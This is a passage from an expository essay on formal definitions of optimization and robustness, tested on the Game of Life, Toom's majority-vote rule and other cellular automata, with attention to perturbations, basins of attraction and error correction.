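A still life gives a very different result. If C contains other still lifes that do not overlap with it and are far enough away, nothing changes in any of these contexts. Each context then produces its own final state, and the minimal property has to contain them all. Not overlapping doesn't guarantee enough distance. In the drawing below, a boat and a block have one empty column between them.

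```
.O....
O.O.OO
OO..OO
```

Both patterns are still lifes on their own, and no live cell of the boat lies under the block's mask. But the two off cells between them, in the middle and bottom rows, each have three live neighbours and will turn on. A context set that leaves out patterns this close to the block avoids the problem.

There can also be more than one minimal property. A horizontal blinker on an empty grid achieves two properties, one containing only the horizontal bar and the other only the vertical bar. Each has one member, so neither is smaller than the other. If the definition required fixing instead of achieving, the only minimal property would be the one that contains both bars, which seems a better description of what a blinker does.

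### Corrections from readers

Several details above differ from what Krakovna and Kumar first published. Alex Altair, who liked the approach, sent them a list of what he called nit-picks, and they revised the post in response.

They originally gave still lifes a period of 0. Altair pointed out that if blinkers have period 2, still lifes must have period 1, since they return to the same state after every generation.

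The original post also said that an eater copes with any *spaceships* travelling in its direction. Altair thought that it copes only with gliders on one specific diagonal, and possibly only if they arrive in the right phase of their cycle. The revised post says "gliders", but still describes them only as travelling in the eater's direction.

After another exchange with readers, Krakovna and Kumar withdrew the empty board as an example of an optimizing system because they realized that every finite pattern would qualify by the same argument.

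Altair's most substantial correction concerned the eater's basin, which the original post identified with the contexts that contain only approaching spaceships. Altair objected that the basin had to be larger, because many patterns die out by themselves. For example, a single live cell far from the eater disappears after one generation and leaves the eater alone on the grid, so that context belongs to the basin too. Krakovna and Kumar now say only that the basin contains all the contexts with approaching gliders.

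## Which changes count as perturbations in a deterministic universe?

Suppose a glider is heading for a block. The rule and the starting configuration determine the collision from generation 0, so the block never departs from what it was going to do. But the glider still disturbs the block in some sense, because the block would have ended up differently on a grid without the glider.

A perturbation in the Game of Life is a difference between two histories, the one that happened and another that someone compares with it, so nobody can find one by inspecting a single history. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint requires an optimizing system to be physically closed, but in his examples an intruder knocks down a wall and a person overwrites a square-root program's estimate, and both come from outside the system. We can leave where a perturbation comes from vague for real chambers and computers,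 since none of them is perfectly closed. The Game of Life is perfectly closed, so anyone who applies the definition to it has to specify the other history.

### Four ways to get a second history

Let s be the configuration from which the actual run starts. The second history can differ from the actual one in four ways:

```
actual run                s      →  step(s)      →  step²(s)      →  ...

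different initial state   s'     →  step(s')     →  step²(s')     →  ...
different context         c'(p)  →  step(c'(p))  →  step²(c'(p))  →  ...
in-flight change          s      →  step(s)      →  u             →  step(u)  →  ...
different rule            s      →  new(s)       →  new²(s)       →  ...
```

If the perturbation is a different initial state s', the original and perturbed histories both obey the rule throughout, and s' can differ from s in any way. A basin of attraction, in the usual sense, is a set of such alternative initial states.

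A change of context keeps the pattern p the same and changes its surroundings from c to c'. Krakovna and Kumar use this kind of perturbation. It restricts the choice of initial states, since c(p) and c'(p) must agree on every cell under the mask.

An in-flight change breaks the rule once. In the diagram, the run follows the rule to generation 1, and then someone puts the grid into a state u that is not the successor of step(s). The run follows the rule again from u. Flint's intruder and his overwritten estimate are both in-flight changes.

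Finally, the rule itself could be different. If live cells survived only with two live neighbours, instead of two or three, a lone block would vanish in one generation because each of its cells has three, while a blinker would keep oscillating. If the altered rule holds for just one generation, the result is the same as switching off the block's four cells, so a temporary rule change is just another in-flight change. A permanent rule change is a different kind of perturbation, because the new rule has its own basins and we can no longer use the old ones to predict where a run will end.

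Flint's examples do not change the laws of physics. Vanessa Kosoy, in her review of his essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, asks for something closer to a change of rule. She argues that an agent, unlike a mere optimizing system, can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The class could include universes with different laws, or equally one set of laws with many starting points.

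### Is the condition about perturbations redundant?

In her review, Kosoy called Flint's condition about changes along the way redundant, provided that the changes leave the system in its basin. This is easy to prove for a deterministic system and finitely many such changes.

Let T be the target set, and let B be the set of configurations from which an undisturbed run reaches T. Suppose someone changes the state several times and then stops, and let u be the state immediately after the last change. From then on, the rule alone determines each state from the one before it, so the rest of the history is identical to an undisturbed run from u. It therefore reaches T if and only if u is in B.

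For example, after someone overwrote the square-root program's estimate with 3, iterations 4, 5 and 6 were identical to the first three iterations of a run with a first guess of 3. The previous estimate, 1.01195, no longer had any effect.

The proof is slightly more general than Kosoy needs, because it still holds if earlier changes move the system out of its basin, provided that the last one returns it.

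It helps if T is stable, because a run that starts in B then stays in B until something disturbs it. If T instead contains only a lone glider at one position, an undisturbed glider passes through T once and then leaves B for good. The proof assumes there is a last change, so it does not cover disturbances that go on forever.

Within those limits I see no way around Kosoy's argument.

Deleting the condition would not change which systems satisfy the definition. But it would leave open which changes keep a system in its basin, a question the condition seemed to answer. These changes can be completely different for two systems with basins of the same size.

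In this example, the world has three cells and therefore eight states, and 000 is the only target. In both systems below, four states lead to 000 within one generation, and the other four never change.

```
            lead to 000            never change

system A    000 001 010 100        011 101 110 111
system B    000 011 101 110        001 010 100 111
```

Suppose each system is at 000 and someone toggles one cell. System A returns to 000 in the next generation, whichever cell was toggled, and system B never returns. If someone toggles two cells at once, system B recovers and system A does not. Someone who compared only the sizes of the basin and the target would rate the two systems equally.

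A useful condition would name a set of changes, such as all single toggles, and require that each leave the system in B. Flint's robustness scale requires this information. Flint limits his claim about the square-root program to changes in the one variable that holds the estimate, but his definition mentions only "perturbations".

### Disturbances that obey the rule

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar mention in-flight changes as a possible basis for an alternative definition. They prefer embedded perturbations because many disturbances can arise without breaking the automaton's rule. The drawback is that an embedded perturbation needs a source within the automaton.

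The default mask shields a block's four cells in generation 0, so all four are still on in generation 1. A context can remove one of them in generation 2 at the earliest, whereas a person could do so in generation 1. The difference grows with the size of the pattern. If a machine is a thousand cells across, nothing in the context can affect its middle for about 500 generations, and anything that gets there has to pass through the outer parts first.

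An embedded perturbation comes from something else on the grid, such as an approaching glider. If the target is a grid containing only the pattern, the pattern has to both survive the glider and eliminate it. A person who toggles a cell is not on the grid, so the pattern only has to recover from the change.

One advantage of embedded perturbations is that we can list them all, at least over short periods. The next state of a block and its margin depends on those sixteen cells and the ring of twenty cells around them. The ring has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, and a computer can quickly try every one. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* reports a similar enumeration of the glider's reactions to every perturbation that its immediate environment can produce. Longer periods are much harder to enumerate, since over two generations the block and its margin depend on 48 outside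 cells, which have about 281 trillion possible states.

### Some changes have no possible cause on the grid

There are in-flight changes that no context can reproduce. Suppose someone interrupts a run and puts the grid into a Garden of Eden, a configuration with no predecessor. No context could have led to that configuration after one or more generations, because the state just before it would be a predecessor.

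Writing a whole Garden of Eden onto the grid is a drastic intervention, but toggling a single cell can be enough. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, describe an infinite still life called köynnös (Finnish for "vine"), which repeats a tile of six cells by three. Its only predecessor is itself. If finitely many of its cells are changed, the difference spreads by one column per generation and never disappears.

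Toggling one cell of köynnös produces a grid with no predecessor. If it had a predecessor x, then x would have to match köynnös away from the toggled cell, because the toggled grid is ordinary köynnös there. So x could differ from köynnös in only finitely many cells. It would have to differ somewhere, because the successor of köynnös is köynnös without the toggle. But any such difference would spread to at least two columns by the next generation, and the toggled grid differs from köynnös in only one.

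This can happen even on a grid with finitely many live cells. Salo and Törmä construct a piece of 61 by 55 cells that has no predecessor once its middle cell is toggled. Someone could start with an intact piece one cell larger on every side, on an otherwise empty grid. After one generation the edges may have changed, but the central 61 by 55 cells are still intact. Toggling the middle cell then puts the grid in a state that no context could have produced.

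Other changes could have had a cause, but only a recent one. Salo and Törmä proved that for every n, some configuration has a predecessor n generations back but none n + 1 generations back. (Conway offered $50 in 1972 for a proof of the case n = 1, which stayed open until 2016.) If someone puts the grid into such a state with n = 10 at generation 50, that state could have evolved from a start ten generations earlier, but not from any start fifty generations earlier. Salo and Törmä also found a finite pattern that can appear on the grid only if it was already there one generation before, so a run that starts without it can gain it only if someone inserts it.

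In a deterministic universe, if something had gone differently at noon, either the past would have been different too or the laws would have failed for a moment. David Lewis, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), preferred a brief failure of the laws, a small "miracle" shortly before noon, which leaves most of the past unchanged. When an altered grid has predecessors, we can attribute the change to either a different past or a miracle. Köynnös with one cell toggled has no predecessor, so the change requires a miracle.

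### Adding the experimenter to the world

A commenter on Krakovna and Kumar's post doubted that external perturbations differ fundamentally from embedded ones, since we can always enlarge the configuration space to include the experimenter. The reply was that some external perturbations probably cannot be represented as embedded ones. The toggled köynnös confirms this on the Life grid, but a larger world that includes the experimenter is also possible.

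Let the state of the larger world be a pair (s, e), where s is a grid and e is a finite list of instructions such as "toggle this cell in generation 50". In each generation, the grid follows the usual rule, and then any instruction that is due takes effect. The pair evolves deterministically and nothing outside it interferes, so the toggle in generation 50 is an ordinary event in the larger world.

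The list e plays the same role as a context, so we can test whether a pattern reaches P for every list in some set, as Krakovna and Kumar do for every context in C. Their definition could therefore cover in-flight changes with little modification.

But the larger world is no longer the Game of Life, because its cells disobey Conway's rule whenever an instruction takes effect. It could still be simulated inside the Game of Life. Salo and Törmä note that Life can simulate any two-dimensional cellular automaton, including itself, using a large square of real cells for each simulated one. A builder could simulate a version of Life with extra signals that toggle cells, and could even produce a simulated grid that has no predecessor under the simulated Life rule. The real cells would still obey the real rule throughout. The signal would disturb a simulated block, which consists of a great many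 real cells and is a different object from a real block.

We still need a second history in the larger world. To ask how a pattern would have fared under other instructions, we have to compare (s, e) with (s, e'), which are two initial states of the larger world, itself deterministic. It may be simpler to accept interventions that nothing on the grid could carry out. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward explains causal claims by what would happen under an intervention and does not require the intervention to be physically possible.

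### How large is a change?

Ngo raised a different difficulty in the comments on *The ground of optimization*. A tiny perturbation, such as flicking the off switch of a highly capable AI, can turn a powerful optimizing system into one that optimizes nothing. He argued that to measure the size of perturbations in an interesting way, we need to already know which part of the system does the optimizing. If he is right, a definition of optimization that relies on "small" perturbations is circular.

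If we measure a perturbation on a Life grid by the number of cells it toggles, switching off a vital cell of a machine counts the same as switching on a lone cell in empty space, which has no lasting effect. On a board of 100 by 100 cells with only a block in the middle, a toggle can matter only at the 36 positions within two cells of a live cell. The other 9,964 toggles vanish at once, and the harmless share would be larger on a larger board. The percentage of toggles that a pattern survives therefore depends mostly on how much empty space we choose to include.

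Mathematicians often use another measure, which Salo and Törmä give as one possible distance between configurations. The distance is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the largest number for which the two configurations agree on every cell whose coordinates both lie between −n and n. Toggling a cell ten places to the right of the origin gives a distance of 2⁻⁹, or 1/512. Rewriting every cell more than a hundred places away gives at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so this enormous change counts as far smaller than the single toggle. That is reasonable if the agent sits at the origin, but whoever places the origin there must already have located the agent.

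In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair doubts that any single number can capture robustness, and suggests changing each cell in turn and recording what happens. For each cell on a board containing a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, he would toggle it, run the grid for 1,000 generations and count the gliders. He had not run the test, but he expected a sharp split in which most toggles either would not reduce the number of gliders or would stop production almost completely.

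He then proposes using such tests to find the optimizer, so we would not have to know in advance which part does the optimizing. If a good outcome does not survive changes to certain cells, the optimizer is located in those cells.

Altair recognizes that changing blank cells can create a new glider that, like an asteroid, flies in and destroys the optimizer. He would not count those blank cells as part of the optimizer. He hopes that changing one cell at a time will avoid most such cases, and in empty space it does, because a lone cell dies whereas five toggles can make a glider. On a crowded grid, however, one toggle can destabilize a distant still life and send debris towards the optimizer. Excluding that case requires judging that the debris came from outside the optimizer, but the test was meant to find the optimizer's boundary. Altair's restriction therefore narrows Ngo's objection but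 does not fully answer it.

Ngo's own solution was to define optimization by what a system computes rather than by outcomes. As a first attempt, he suggested that an agent is an optimizer if it uses abstraction to plan towards some goal. He admitted that this excludes evolution and probably needs broadening, but thought it "better to be vaguely right than precisely wrong". His approach may still require comparisons between histories. Saying that a pattern adds two numbers partly means that it would have given the right sum for other numbers, which would require other initial states.

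### Can we do without a second history?

Altair's basic approach doesn't use perturbations. He works with deterministic systems and scores a single trajectory by how far its state moves up an ordering. He has said that this differs from Flint's approach. Whether a trajectory that scores well is also robust is a further question.

The ordering still has to be chosen somehow, and someone could invent one to fit whatever happened. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, does not treat this as a serious threat but says a good definition should deal with it. Flint's defence relied on perturbing the system, and a single trajectory does not include a perturbation.

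A single trajectory also does not show what a pattern contributed. Suppose the ordering prefers fewer live cells, and a block sits on a grid otherwise filled at random. The number of live cells will fall steeply, but it would have done so without the block. Altair's draft therefore compares the trajectory's score with the average over a set of initial conditions, a baseline that consists of other histories.

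In an online discussion about measuring optimization, several people objected to baselines of this kind. They argued that if the world can go only one way, someone with complete information has no relevant alternative to consider. Another participant replied that a controlled experiment can replace the imagined alternative. For a robot that tidies rooms, one can record what happens in a messy room with the robot in it, then set up the same mess without the robot and record what happens there.

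Nobody can recreate a real mess down to the last atom, but it is easy to copy a pattern exactly on a Life grid. We can also put the original and the perturbed copy on the same grid. If they are ten thousand cells apart, neither can affect the other before generation 10,000, so until then we are comparing two regions of a single actual history. This sort of comparison is possible in a deterministic universe, and determinism makes it cleaner.

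The experiment does not determine which control to use, however. Suppose the pattern under test is a block, and the context already has a block in the same place. We could remove the pattern by restoring the context, which leaves a block there, or by switching off every cell under the mask, which leaves nothing. If the target is a block in that place, it is met with or without the pattern under the first control, but only with the pattern under the second. Filan's hidden backups cause the same problem.

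A single control also gives a very coarse result. In the robot example, the participant put the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, so the robot's success was worth log₂(2,048) = 11 bits. On a Life grid with a known starting configuration, the control either reaches the target or doesn't, so the probability is 1 or 0 and the formula gives either zero bits or infinitely many.

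For anything in between, we need a range of starting configurations and a weight for each. Altair suggests taking both from our own uncertainty, arguing that we care about robustness because things we didn't know about may happen. A perturbation would then be a starting configuration we cannot rule out. Two people who know different amounts about the same grid could therefore rate the same pattern differently.

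## What happens when the perturbations never stop?

Flint's condition about changes along the way is redundant only if the changes stop, because the system then has unlimited time to get back to its target. Take a counter that drops by one each generation until it reaches 0, its target, and suppose that each disturbance adds 10. The counter gets back to 0 after any single disturbance, and after any finite number of them. But if a disturbance arrives every five generations, the counter gains ten and loses five each time, so it climbs forever. It never leaves its basin, since every whole number leads down to 0. It just never has enough time to recover. (An eater, which needs a few generations to regain its shape, can be caught out in the same way by gliders that arrive too close together.)

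Mathematicians studying this problem in cellular automata usually assume that every cell has a small probability ε of ending up in the wrong state in each generation. These errors are in-flight perturbations that go on forever. On an infinite grid, some cells go wrong in every generation, so the grid is never exactly in a target such as "all cells off". At best, any given cell is very probably in the right state, however long the run has lasted.

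### Toom's rule

A simple majority vote meets this requirement. In each generation, every cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2022), in *Peierls bounds from Toom contours*, trace the rule to computer simulations that Vasilyev, Petrovskaya and Pyatetski-Shapiro ran in the 1960s. The rule is named after the mathematician Andrei Toom, who found a way to prove that it withstands errors.

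A grid of all 0s never changes under this rule, and neither does a grid of all 1s. Now put a finite island of 1s into a sea of 0s. Let x increase to the east and y to the north, and draw a right triangle around the island, consisting of the cells with x ≥ a, y ≥ b and x + y ≤ c. The proof that the island disappears, which *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (2013) sets out with pictures, looks at three groups of cells:

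- If x < a, the cell and its northern neighbour both lie west of the triangle. Both are 0, so the cell stays 0.
- If y < b, the cell and its eastern neighbour both lie south of the triangle. Both are 0, so the cell stays 0.
- If x + y ≥ c, the northern and eastern neighbours both lie beyond the long side. Both are 0, so the cell is 0 in the next generation, even if it was 1.

After one generation, any remaining 1s therefore lie in the smaller triangle x ≥ a, y ≥ b, x + y ≤ c − 1. The two legs have stayed put and the long side has moved in by one step. The same argument applies again in every later generation, and after c − a − b + 1 generations the triangle contains no cells at all. An island that fits into a square of n by n cells is gone after at most 2n − 1 generations. For a full three-by-three square the bound is five, and the square needs all five:

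```
0      1      2      3      4      5

OOO    OO.    O..    ...    ...    ...
OOO    OOO    OO.    O..    ...    ...
OOO    OOO    OOO    OO.    O..    ...
```

The rule treats the two states alike, so it also erases any finite island of 0s in a sea of 1s.

The lopsided choice of neighbours matters. If each cell instead took the majority of itself and the four neighbours along its sides, the rule would repair a lone wrong cell in one generation, but it would never erase a two-by-two square of 1s. Each cell in the square is a 1 and has two neighbours that are 1s, which makes three votes out of five.

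### What Toom proved

Toom's theorem covers *monotone* automata, in which any cell that would be 1 in the next generation would still be 1 if more of the current cells were switched from 0 to 1. Majority votes are monotone because adding votes for 1 can't remove a majority for 1. An automaton is an *eroder* if every finite set of 1s, with 0s everywhere else, becomes all 0s after finitely many generations.

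The all-0 grid is *stable* if rare errors leave it almost entirely 0 forever. More exactly, start with all 0s and suppose that, for any k different pairs of a cell and a generation, the probability of errors at all k is at most εᵏ. Independent errors satisfy this, and so do some correlated ones. The errors may all favour the same state. The grid is stable if the probability that a cell is 1 has an upper bound that holds for every cell and generation and shrinks to zero as ε does.

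Toom proved in 1980 that for a monotone automaton with two states and a rule that isn't constant, the all-0 grid is stable if and only if the automaton is an eroder. He also found a geometric test for eroders. It uses the smallest sets of neighbours that force a cell to be 0 when they are all 0, and the convex hull of each set, which is the smallest convex shape containing it. The automaton is an eroder exactly when no point belongs to all the hulls. Under Toom's rule, any two of the three voters are enough to force a 0, so the hulls are the three sides of a triangle, which have no point in common. Under the five-cell vote, any three voters are enough, and all ten hulls contain the central cell, so it is not an eroder.

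The five-cell vote fails because it cannot remove a two-by-two square of 1s. Suppose every error turns a cell on, with ε = 0.01. The chance that the four cells of a given square all go wrong in the same generation is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million. Once the square has formed, the errors cannot remove it either. The chance that a given cell is still 0 after a billion generations is therefore below one in twenty thousand, and it keeps falling.

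The other direction, that eroders are stable, is much harder to prove. Gács (2023) outlines the strategy in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*. Suppose that under Toom's rule a cell is 1 late in a run that began with all 0s. If no error struck it, at least two of its three voters were 1 in the generation before, and each of those 1s must be explained in the same way, until every trail ends at an error. Toom found a way to summarize such trails so that at most Cᵏ summaries involve k errors, for some constant C. Each has a probability of at most εᵏ, so the probability of a 1 is at most Cε + (Cε)² + (Cε)³ + ..., which is small when ε is small enough. This counting fails for the five-cell vote, because four errors at any moment in the past could explain a 1 now.

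In simulations by Swart and colleagues, Toom's rule withstands error rates up to about 5.3% when all the errors favour one state. Their 2022 paper proved this only for rates up to 3⁻²¹, about one in ten billion, and Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025), in *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours*, raised the proven bound to one in 12,000.

### Recovery and endurance can come apart

An automaton in Toom's class that recovers from every finite disturbance can also withstand an endless series of rare ones. This can fail for automata outside the class. Gács describes a monotone three-state automaton, due to de Menezes and Toom, that erases every finite disturbance but takes time proportional to the square of the disturbance's width to erase some of them. If all errors favour one state, this automaton eventually loses all information about its initial state, however rare the errors are.

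The reason is that errors favouring the island push its edges outward at some constant speed, however slow, while an island of width n that takes about n² generations to vanish shrinks at an average speed of only about 1/n. A large enough island will therefore grow, and on an infinite grid, errors will produce an island that large somewhere. Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, conclude that an automaton can remember its starting state under biased errors only if it corrects a region of errors in a time proportional to the region's width, as Toom's rule does.

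An automaton can withstand constant errors even if it cannot recover from a single disturbance. Pajouheshgar and colleagues trained small neural networks to find new rules, and one of these rules leaves certain small islands in place forever if no errors occur. In simulations with a moderate rate of errors biased against the islands, the errors dislodge them and the rule then removes them. This automaton would fail a test that applies one disturbance and no further errors, although it keeps its state when errors of this kind continue.

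### Life with random errors

Life is not monotone, because adding live cells can kill cells that would otherwise have survived. A lone block survives forever, but if all the remaining cells on the grid are also live, every cell has eight live neighbours and the whole grid is empty one generation later. Toom's theorem therefore does not establish whether Life is stable under constant perturbation.

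In *Squeezing codes*, Lake and Ro (2025) list Life among the automata that can retain information when there are no errors, and add that nearly all of these lose it rapidly at any nonzero error rate. In *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) worked out how toggling a single cell damages Life's small patterns, assuming that errors are so rare that everything settles down before the next one. Of the 36 toggles that could affect a lone block, 28 destroy it or turn it into something else. For example, adding a live cell that touches the block diagonally turns it into a boat. The eight harmless toggles are at the block's own four cells, which grow back, and at the four corners of the surrounding six-by-six square.

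A blinker has 25 harmful toggles, a glider 32 (averaged over its phases), a boat 33 and a beehive 38. If each cell goes wrong once in a million generations on average, a block lasts about 36,000 generations (1,000,000 / 28). *Resilient Life*, by Cika, Cohen and colleagues, subjected many patterns to various perturbations and likewise found that recovery is rare.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas also looked for "immortal" patterns, which single toggles could change into one another but never into an empty grid or unlimited growth. They found none among the patterns that a block can turn into on square grids with joined edges, from five by five up to ten by ten cells. It is not known whether the infinite grid has any. The empty grid recovers from every error in their model, but only because the model excludes simultaneous errors. With ordinary random errors, three neighbouring cells will sometimes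 switch on together and form a block or a blinker.

Higher error rates make survival harder to interpret. *Thermodynamics in Stochastic Conway Game of Life* (2023) reports simulations in which populations die out sooner as the error rate rises from 0 to 2%, but last longer at higher rates. Above 18%, they practically never die out. At those rates the errors keep creating live cells, so a grid that never empties is not evidence that any pattern has survived.

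Timing errors matter too. If each cell randomly skips a small share of its updates, the average density of live cells hardly changes. When cells skip more than about 9% of their updates, the grid changes from its usual sparse state to a dense, labyrinth-like one, according to measurements by Blok and Bergersen cited in *Perturbing the topology of the Game of Life increases its robustness*.

### Other rules that withstand errors

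Recent work has found many more simple automata like Toom's rule, which long seemed to be almost the only one of its kind. Pajouheshgar and colleagues proved that a majority vote among some of the cells in a three-by-three square preserves either uniform state under rare errors if and only if the set of voting cells changes shape when rotated by half a turn. Toom's rule meets this condition, but the five-cell vote does not. Of 1,000 rules they trained, 37 withstood errors in simulation, and none of those was a majority vote.

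Lake and Ro's automata work by squeezing. In one of them, even generations turn a cell to 0 if it or its northern or southern neighbour is 0, and odd generations turn a cell to 1 if it or its eastern or western neighbour is 1. An island of 1s gets shorter and wider until it has no height left. A column of nine 1s goes through these sizes:

```
generation    0   1   2    3    4    5    6    7   8   9
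cells on      9   7   21   15   25   15   21   7   9   0
```

The number of wrong cells nearly triples before it reaches zero. If "tends to move towards the target" meant "has fewer wrong cells each generation", this system would not qualify, even though it always reaches the target. Counting wrong cells is the obvious measure of closeness, and it fails here, so Ngo's demand for such a measure is harder to meet than it looks.

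All these results initially assume that every cell updates at the same moment, which requires a perfectly reliable clock. Chakraborty and Lee (2026) proved in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* that the squeezing automaton still preserves both uniform states when cells update at independent random times. They also constructed new two- and three-dimensional rules that do the same.

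### A robust optimizing system without an agent

Toom's automaton fits Flint's definition very well. Let the target be the all-0 grid. The basin includes every grid with finitely many 1s, and the automaton still reaches the target after any finite number of finite changes. It also keeps almost every cell at 0 when rare errors never stop. Few of the physical systems in Flint's essay could match that. Yet the automaton consists of identical cells that each take the majority state of three cells. No part of it has a plan, a model of its surroundings or a specialized role.

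Flint could accept this, since he already counts a tree as an optimizing system, and a tree has no separate optimizing part either. On his scales, the automaton would score high on robustness and very low on duality. It would also score very low on retargetability, because switching the target from all 0s to all 1s requires changing infinitely many cells. But this example means that robustness, even against endless disturbance, is not a sign of agency.

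Krakovna and Kumar's version gives an odder result, because under Toom's rule even the *empty* pattern is robust for the all-0 grid within the set of all finite contexts. The rule alone returns the grid to all 0s. Life's rule doesn't correct errors this way, so a pattern in Life would probably need its own repair machinery to survive random errors.

Toom's rule can also protect more than a uniform grid. In 1988, Gács and John Reif used it to build a reliable computer out of unreliable cells. Their design takes any one-dimensional automaton and stores each cell's state in every cell of its own plane. In each generation, Toom's rule first corrects errors within each plane, and then the original automaton's rule acts across the planes. For a computation that uses S cells for T steps, the planes can be finite, with sides that grow only like the logarithm of S × T.

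In one dimension geometry no longer helps, and no monotone two-state automaton can erase both kinds of island. Gács (2018), in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, groups cells into blocks that simulate the cells of a more reliable automaton. Those simulated cells form blocks that simulate a still more reliable automaton, and so on without end. The cells need very many states, and Lake and Ro report that the design is so complicated that even simulating it has proved daunting. Pajouheshgar and colleagues compare it to the genetic code of an elaborate artificial organism. Gács's automaton has far more of the internal organization that people associate with agents than a three-cell vote does. But both can preserve a single bit forever if errors are rare enough, so a test of that ability alone would not distinguish them.

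## Does every deterministic system pass the basin test?

Toom's rule passes Flint's test because it repairs errors, but a rule that repairs nothing may also pass. Any rule that sends different configurations to the same successor can have a basin with a smaller target set, even if nothing in the system looks like optimization.

### Basins on a finite grid

A four-by-four grid of cells with opposite edges joined has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 configurations, so any run must eventually repeat one. Each configuration has only one successor, so the run then repeats the same cycle forever. Every configuration therefore leads to exactly one cycle, and the basins of the cycles cover the whole space without overlapping.

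Now let the target set contain every configuration that lies on a cycle. A finite grid reaches this target from any start, even after any finite number of changes from outside, because the basin contains every configuration. If two configurations share a successor, there are fewer successors than configurations, so some configuration has no predecessor and can't lie on a cycle. The target is then smaller than the basin, so every irreversible deterministic rule on a finite grid passes the test. Under a reversible rule, no basin is larger than its cycle, and a comment on *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* rules out long-term optimization in such a world for this reason.

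Life on a three-by-three grid is small enough to work out completely by hand. With opposite edges joined, each cell's eight neighbours are the other eight cells, so what happens next depends only on how many cells are live:

```
live cells now    next generation    configurations of this kind

0, 1 or 2         empty                46
3                 all nine live        84
4                 no change           126
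5 to 9            empty               256
```

With three live cells, each live cell has two live neighbours and each dead cell has three, so every cell is live in the next generation. The grid is empty one generation later. OEIS, a database of integer sequences, lists a row of three live cells as one starting pattern that gives the longest run without a repeat on this grid.

There are 127 cycles, all of length one: the empty grid and the 126 configurations with four live cells. The empty grid's basin contains 386 configurations. Each four-cell configuration is alone in its basin. Toggling any one cell leaves three or five live cells, which leads to the empty grid.

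So whether the grid passes depends on the target. It fails for the same reason as the bottle cap if the target is one particular four-cell configuration, but it passes from all 512 starts if the target is the set of all 127 configurations that never change.

### A rule picked at random

Suppose we choose each configuration's successor uniformly at random from all N configurations. Finch (2022) notes in *Components and Cycles of Random Mappings* that such a rule still sorts the configurations into separate components, each with exactly one cycle. How many configurations lie on those cycles?

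A start lies on a cycle if its run comes back to it before repeating anything else. The chance that this happens at exactly generation k is

```
(1 − 1/N) (1 − 2/N) ... (1 − (k − 1)/N)  ×  1/N
```

Each bracket is the chance that the next configuration is new, and the last factor is the chance that the run then returns to its starting configuration. To get the expected number of configurations on cycles, we sum this product over all k and multiply by the N possible starts, which cancels the 1/N. For large N the result is close to √(πN/2), which on the four-by-four grid is about 321 of the 65,536 configurations, or one in 204.

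On average, a random rule's largest basin contains about three-quarters of all configurations. *The Deepest Cycle of a Random Mapping* (2023) shows that the cycle in this basin contains nearly 55% of all configurations that lie on cycles. On the four-by-four grid, a random rule therefore typically takes about 50,000 configurations into a cycle of about 176.

A cellular automaton is not a random rule in this sense, since all its cells follow the same local instructions. For a three-by-three grid, the formula predicts about 28 configurations on cycles, but Life has 127. Andrew Wuensche, who draws complete diagrams of basins, gives exact counts for a random Boolean network, a relative of cellular automata in which each cell has its own rule and takes inputs from randomly chosen cells. His example has 13 cells with three inputs each, so it has 8,192 states. These fall into 15 basins of 68 to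 2,724 states, with cycles 1 to 7 states long. At most 99 states can therefore lie on cycles, not far below the 113 that the formula predicts. In one basin of 604 states, 523 have no predecessor.

The smallest of Wuensche's basins is more than nine times as large as the longest cycle, so every attractor in that network would pass the test on its own. On the small Life grid, only the empty configuration would pass. A finite non-reversible system always has some target that passes, but a target named in advance may not.

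### Ashby's argument about equilibrium

The British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby (1962) argued in *Principles of the self-organizing system* that every isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop "organisms" adapted to their "environments". He welcomed this conclusion, which other people treat as an objection. The core of his argument, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, is that systems in general go to equilibrium and most states are not equilibria, so a system on its way there passes from a larger number of states to a smaller one. Ashby considered this selection in a purely objective sense, because the system leaves some states and stays in others. He wrote that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection".

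One of his examples is a computer memory filled with random digits. The machine repeatedly multiplies two digits and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. An even digit never becomes odd, but an odd digit becomes even when it is replaced after being multiplied by an even one, so the odd digits disappear. A zero never changes, and any digit replaced after being multiplied by zero becomes zero. If the memory has at least one zero and the machine keeps pairing digits at random, the zeros eventually take over, and someone who saw only the later states might think they were well adapted to the memory.

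This system does very well on Flint's test. The target is a single configuration, and the basin contains every store with a zero in it. Overwriting any number of digits makes no difference as long as one zero is left.

Ashby did not think that selection required anything in the machine to do the selecting. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he even denied in the same essay that systems organize themselves. By "organization" he meant the rule that takes present states to future ones, and a rule that seems to change with the state is really a different rule that doesn't change.

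His premise about equilibrium is too strong. A reversible system on a finite grid never settles into a smaller set of states, and a run on an infinite Life grid may never repeat a state. A lone glider, for example, is in a new configuration every generation. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, describes two kinds of pattern that would keep adding live cells forever: a "gun" that repeatedly shoots out moving objects, and a "puffer train" that leaves live cells behind as it moves. Enthusiasts have since found both.

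Where the premise does hold, the step from equilibrium to adaptation is weaker than it sounds. When a randomly filled Life grid settles, the blocks in the ash all have empty margins because the blocks that formed in busier places were destroyed by their surroundings. The survivors fit the surroundings they happen to have, but that is little evidence of how they would do elsewhere. A system that always reaches an equilibrium also need not reach the same one from many starts. On the three-by-three grid, 126 configurations are already at equilibrium, and no other configuration leads to any of them. Ashby's selection includes these configurations, while Flint's definition would exclude each of them as a target.

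### Choosing the target afterwards

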